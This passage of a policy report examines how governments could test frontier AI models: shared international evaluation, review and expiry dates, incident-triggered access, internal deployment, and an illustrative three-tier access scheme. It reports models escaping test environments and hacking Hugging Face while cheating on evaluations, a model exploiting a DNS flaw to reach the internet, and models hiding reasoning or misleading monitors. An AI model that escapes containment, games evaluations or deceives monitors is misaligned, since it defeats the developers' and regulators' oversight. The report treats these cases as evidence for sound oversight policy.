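| Each government tests separately, at the same time | 20 | Three teams with access | High | Depend on published reports, which may conflict |
| The home government goes first, then the others | 40 | Three teams, but foreign access starts later | High, if the home government lets the others test | Wait longer for foreign reports |
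| Evaluators test jointly | 20, plus time to agree on a plan | One shared set-up is possible | Medium | Can contribute experts |
| One government tests and the others accept its results | 20 | One team | Low | Can use the results if the tester shares them |

Separate testing is best for catching mistakes. If three teams each independently found half of a model's serious weaknesses, together they would miss only an eighth. Teams that run the same tests gain much less. Foreign testers can also protect the developer's own country. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. But developers may have to satisfy several governments that use different methods, which CEPA fears will become a confusing patchwork.

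Letting the home government go first gives it time to protect its own networks. Under Executive Order 14409, AISI could start testing when the trusted partners get access, so this head start needn't delay a release if the partner stage is long enough. If the developer releases the model to the public as soon as the American review ends, AISI gets no time to test it before release. Going first also gives the home government leverage over its allies, because it can make their access depend on unrelated favours.

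Joint testing can be quick. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it, and six weeks after the United States had barred foreigners from Anthropic's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the two governments agreed to develop tests together in April 2024. However, members of a joint team can all miss the same problem, and one partner may soften a finding to keep the other involved. Letting each institute publish a dissent would help.

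In other fields, governments often accept another government's results, which is called mutual recognition when it works both ways. The EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, after checking that each other's inspectors were competent. But an AI test score depends on the checkpoint, the prompts and the token limit, so a government that accepts a score needs to know all three. Anyone would find it hard to rely on CAISI's results now that it has stopped publishing them. The United States could share classified results with close intelligence partners such as Britain and Australia, but probably not with Kenya.

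The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a government that relies on another's tests should keep the power to act alone. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the American approval of the plane. After the second crash, China grounded it on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, before the United States did on 13 March. A country without its own evaluators would struggle to know when to disagree with the government it relies on.

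A combination of exclusive and joint testing would probably work best. The US government could have a model to itself for five working days, and then AISI and other trusted institutes would join the testing. Everyone would finish within 25 working days instead of 40. If American officials wanted longer alone, they would have to explain why to the other governments. The institutes could divide the subjects between them but have at least two teams check any result that might affect the release. They would also send a summary to governments that have no evaluator.

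### What the network of institutes has produced

Ten members already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

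The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights were already public. The testers ran the model on two platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results. Governments need this kind of comparison before they can rely on each other's test results, because their software might produce different scores for the same model.

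The second exercise, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. For the language part, the institutes tested two open-weight models in English and nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and that AI judges were not always as reliable as human reviewers. Smaller institutes have an advantage here, because a Kenyan team can notice that a model gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili even if testers working in English see only refusals.

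In July 2025, nine of the ten members, all except the United States, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity. In the work Singapore led, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages, and both people and two other models judged the results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) says the main aim was to learn how to test agents, so governments can learn little from the results about whether a particular model is dangerous.

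*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of the role each institute played, found no later published exercise, but the network published its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. American officials have remained involved in this kind of work, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* shows.

The network has made progress on shared methods, but its exercises haven't tested whether members would trust each other with an unreleased closed model. Membership doesn't entitle an institute to receive one. The American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 are better evidence that governments can share access to such a model, but they involved only two governments, which have close intelligence ties.

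### The EU's bargaining power and new institutes

The EU is in a stronger position than Britain because it can fine a developer that refuses it access to a model, while Britain's AISI can only remind a company of a voluntary agreement. If the White House asked OpenAI to keep a model from the European Commission, OpenAI could answer that European law required it to cooperate with the Commission.

This power is much weaker before release, because the AI Act applies to models that developers put on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission probably couldn't have demanded access. A developer that disliked the Commission's requests could also launch later in Europe. If the United States went beyond a request and imposed export controls, a developer might have to break one government's law to obey the other's, or withdraw the model from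 Europe.

Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes since 2024, according to CEPA. In April 2026 the British government said it would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

A new institute would add most by covering a subject that others cover badly. Germany has large chemical and machinery industries, so a German institute could recruit people who know how chemical plants and industrial control systems work to judge whether a model's plan for attacking a factory was realistic. Repeating AISI's cyber tests would add less and would still mean giving another team access to the model. The AI Act would not let a German institute demand access to models, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. But the Commission could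 use German specialists as outside experts in its evaluations.

### An international inspection body

Some researchers want a single international body to take over part of this work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would grow out of the network of institutes, monitor whether countries regulated frontier AI properly, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries that didn't comply would lose access to advanced chips. The agency could help states with no evaluator, because its inspectors would also work on their behalf.

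The main objection is that the agency would need the consent of the United States and China, which have the most to hide from foreign inspectors. Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and the organization soon had 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The threat to withhold chips is also less useful against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

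The US and China have discussed more modest steps. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out ways to share methods of testing advanced AI and to warn each other about safety problems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). An emergency channel for serious AI incidents, which Bessent had discussed with China's vice premier in September, was not yet operating. Sharing test methods wouldn't require either country to show the other an unreleased model, so it is probably a more realistic first step than inspections.

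## Changing the arrangement as capabilities grow

Rules about frontier models go out of date quickly. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which defines the capabilities it treats as most dangerous, because its models are approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. Much of the document dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A company can rewrite its own policy at any time, but a government may need the consent of a legislature, several agencies or the developers to change its rules.

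It therefore helps to decide in advance how the rules will change. In a 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental regulation, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen called this "planned adaptation", in which a regulator commits to gathering new evidence and revising its rules in response. Governments that test models already gather much of this evidence, since every test records what the latest models can do, but most lack a rule about who must act on it and by when.

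### Review dates and expiry dates

The simplest device is a deadline, set by the legislature, for the regulator to review the rules. Changes then don't have to wait for a scandal. But regulators can miss the deadline. Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air-quality standards every five years, but the agency left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 per cent.

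AI rules need much more frequent reviews. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its EU safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in less than six months. OpenAI must also revise a report when further training changes a model's capabilities, and this requirement probably matters more than the six-month limit.

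An expiry date, like the one in the Great American AI Act's section on CAISI, puts more pressure on legislators because the rules lapse unless they act. However, a useful law can lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it.

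De Mooy suggests a different kind of expiry, in which the review scheme would lapse or go back to Congress for renewal if the reviewing agency repeatedly failed to publish its required reports. This would discourage secrecy, but an administration that wanted to end testing could do so by not reporting. Sending the scheme back to Congress while testing continued would avoid that problem.

### Adjustable thresholds and moving standards

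An agency with the power to amend a threshold can do so faster than a legislature. When the European Commission changes the AI Act's compute threshold, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. The NSA's director could change the classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 more quickly, but developers might not find out until the change affected one of their models.

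The agency should be able to raise or lower a threshold. In 2024, Belfield described compute thresholds as intended to rise over time so that they covered only a small number of frontier systems. More efficient training is a reason to lower them, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't let officials do that. Even an agency with the power to lower a threshold may not use it, because the companies that would then be covered have a strong reason to lobby against the change.

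The EU's Code of Practice ties the standard for evaluators' access to the "state of the art", so the standard can rise as the best methods improve, without an official starting the change. Anthropic arguably raised that standard for other developers when it gave METR employee-level access.

But a developer may not know what the duty requires until a regulator or court decides. Charnock and colleagues accept that the access levels they match to the Code's standards may change over time. A standard based on industry practice also rises slowly if every company gives evaluators as little access as possible. The Commission could reduce both problems by publishing a yearly list of the methods it considers state of the art.

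### What drug regulators do

Access can also deepen as a model becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already ties the company's own safeguards to capability. It requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development for one with "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. A government could use similar thresholds to decide when its evaluators get access and how much they see.

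Drug regulation has worked in stages for decades. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company sends its plans and evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company can begin testing after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The first trials typically involve 20 to 100 people, the next up to several hundred, and the last 300 to 3,000. The company must report unexpected, life-threatening reactions within seven days, and the FDA can stop a trial at any stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this early oversight with AI rules, which mostly apply when a company releases a model.

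Stages can fail if regulators let a product advance before the evidence is complete. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs on early signs of benefit, on condition that the company runs a further trial. It approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on this basis in 2011. In 2019 the further trial found no benefit, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. By then Congress had given the agency power to require that such trials be under way before approval. Officials who allow a limited AI release before testing is complete should likewise make sure that the remaining tests have already started.

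The comparison with drug trials has limits because a model may change every week, while a drug stays chemically the same from one trial to the next. Drug trials also take years, so an AI regulator that copied their pace would still be testing a model long after newer models had replaced it.

### Changing the rules after an incident

Many of the changes developers made in 2026 followed accidents. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

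By mid-August OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, isolated its models more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

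Reviews after an incident are fast because everyone can see the problem, but the fixes may not prevent a different failure. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's account.

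A government can respond to an incident only if it learns of it. According to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading of the state laws, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours. If the September escape had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by about 23 September but could have waited until 5 October, after its pause had ended, to report it to California. Neither law gives the state a way to verify what a company reports.

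Pressure for stronger reporting rules has grown. De Mooy describes a proposed AI Incident Reporting Act that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

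An incident could also trigger access. For example, a developer whose model broke into another company's systems might have to preserve that version and give government evaluators ten working days to examine it and the records of what it did. This would apply even if the developer never planned to release the model. The rule would have to be limited to serious incidents. Spending ten evaluator-days on each of California's 80 alleged incidents would take 800 evaluator-days, nearly two-thirds of the work in the lighter yearly testing plan described earlier.

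The trigger still depends on someone reporting the incident, and a company may prefer to stay quiet. Protecting employees who speak up would help. Kwon and Casper found such protection for some employees in California's law but none in New York's.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, is the hardest current case. Anthropic disclosed in August that it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data. It had no plans to release the model, which it described as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller improvement than Mythos was over Opus 4.6. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

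By November the gap between unreleased and public models seemed larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

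The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check how the models behaved. But there is public evidence that the companies have stronger models than they sell, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

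Anthropic is right that internal use carries risks of its own. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and more privileges, such as permission to change experimental code or start training runs. A misaligned model with those privileges could insert flaws into the company's software or corrupt the next model's training data. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover internal use as well as public releases.

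Testing before release misses models that companies keep internal. The 30-day period under Executive Order 14409 ends at a planned release to partners, so it never starts if the company plans no release. Strict release rules could encourage companies to keep their best models internal and sell products made with them.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, while Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that it doesn't. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, so a developer might avoid the issue by keeping a model away from its European staff. The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research.

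California and New York do cover internal use, but they require quarterly risk summaries and give the state no access to the model. A company that started using a model the day after sending its summary could wait about three months before reporting it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting test scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It also proposes disclosing how long models work without human direction and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Because some of this information could help competitors, companies would share the sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outsiders.

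Disclosure is also under consideration in Washington. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. After the Axios story, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year, according to IBTimes UK.

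### When evaluators should get access

OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Alignment matters more once employees start using a model, because the model may then have access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI runs these reviews itself, but government evaluators could test models at the same points.

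| Point of access | What evaluators could find | What they would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the product | Models that stay inside the company, and harm during earlier staff use | Later sales |
| Before staff use | Dangerous abilities and ways out of the company's isolation | Failures that appear only in long, real work | Slower research |
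| During training | Sudden gains in ability, and training that rewards cheating | Effects of tools and training added later | Repeated tests and exposure of the company's closest secrets |

The cost to the government would be modest. In the earlier staffing example, a full test took 60 evaluator-days and a light one took eight. Running light tests on six training checkpoints and a full test on the finished model would take 108 evaluator-days, or $216,000 at $2,000 a day, compared with $120,000 for the full test alone.

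The developer could lose much more by waiting. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If that is accurate, a developer that delayed such a model by 20 working days would lose up to 60 days of work at the old pace. The real loss would be smaller, because staff would still have the previous model. But a company that waited could fall behind one that didn't, so voluntary government access before staff use is unlikely to last unless all the leading developers agree to it.

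Access during training is also harder to arrange. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, so outside evaluators would have to work inside its systems or get copies of checkpoints. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, is already examining whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developer's controls and whether any model tried to during internal use.

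Testing before staff use wouldn't catch everything either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a small group at the company used a model built for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. So evaluators should also see the monitoring records from the first weeks of staff use.

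A government could start with less intrusive requirements. Belfield suggested that companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting a run. Part of the industry has moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A government could ask for that documentation before it had enough evaluators to test every checkpoint.

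### An illustration with three tiers

The following scheme is an illustration, and no government uses it. Evaluators give a helpful-only version of each model 20 attempts to attack a simulated network without defenders and 20 to attack one with active defenders. AL1, AL2 and AL3 are the black-box, grey-box and white-box access levels described earlier.

| Tier | Trigger | Depth | Window | Consequence |
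|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No successful attack | AL1 | 5 working days before release | Private advice, and release goes ahead |
| 2 | Any success against the undefended network | AL2 | A two-day light test before staff use, and 20 working days before release | Developer must fix any universal jailbreak before general release |
| 3 | Any success against the defended network, or a real escape from isolation | AL3 | Light tests during training, 20 working days before staff use and 20 before release | Developer must fix every known escape before staff use, and officials must give a written decision on release |

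A developer's first model starts in tier 1. Each later model starts in the highest tier that any of the developer's earlier models reached, released or not, so evaluators know when to begin. A model moves up as soon as it meets the trigger for a higher tier.

Model A fails all 40 attempts. Evaluators finish in five days, and the developer releases it on schedule.

Model B also starts in tier 1, but on the second day it succeeds in nine of 20 attacks on the undefended network. It moves to tier 2, which extends its testing window from five working days to 20 and delays its release by three weeks. Evaluators find a universal jailbreak on day 12, the developer takes five days to fix it, and evaluators spend the last three days checking the fix.

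The developer plans to use Model C only internally, so a scheme based on release would never test it. Under this arrangement, it starts in tier 2 and gets a light test before staff can use it. It succeeds in 19 of 20 attacks on the undefended network and three of 20 on the defended one, which puts it in tier 3. During the 20-day window, evaluators give it 300 chances to escape from a copy of the company's isolated systems. It escapes three times, each time through the same faulty network setting. After the developer fixes the setting, another 300 runs produce no escapes.

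By the 3/n formula, Model C's true escape rate could still be about 1 per cent. That is too high for a model that staff might run thousands of times a day, so the developer should begin with a small group and close monitoring. The next model would start in tier 3 and get light tests during training.

The scheme can also put a model in the wrong tier. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent against the defended network would have about a 36 per cent chance of failing all 20 attempts (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Evaluators could run more attempts whenever a model came close to succeeding.

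A developer might also avoid the test required before staff use a model by calling that use "research". The rule could instead apply when a model starts doing what Charnock and colleagues call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems. This definition would cover Model C even if only a few employees used it.

### Fixed rules or official discretion

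Model C's near-perfect score on the undefended network shows how a fixed rule becomes outdated. That test could no longer distinguish Model C from a stronger successor, so officials would need to replace it. If a statute specified the test, they would have to wait for the legislature to change it, and meanwhile companies could design their models around the old rule.

Officials with complete discretion could act immediately, but personal connections may then matter more than evidence. Before the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already involved with the Mythos rollout because large banks planned to use it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Adam Gleave, head of the safety research firm FAR.AI, as saying "things feel very ad hoc". There is no public evidence that Amazon got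 special treatment, but a company without such contacts might not have known whom to approach.

The best compromise is probably to fix the procedure in law and let officials update the technical details. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, release by default when it ends, written reasons, and a closed list of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials could then change the tests and thresholds often, and companies would still know how long a review could last and what could follow from it.

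Gottheimer's American AI Security Act partly follows this design. According to MeriTalk, it fixes the review period and the consequence of a missed deadline, while the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the NSA and others. In the illustration, the law would also fix the windows and consequences, and officials could change the simulated networks or the number of successes that moves a model up a tier.

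Even under a fixed procedure, officials who can change a threshold during a review could lower it to catch a company they dislike or raise it to clear one they favour. A review should therefore normally finish under the rules that applied when it began, and rule changes should come with perhaps 30 days' public notice. If a new danger is too urgent for that, officials could make an emergency change immediately, but it would apply to every developer and lapse after 60 days unless they published their reasons and confirmed it through the normal process.
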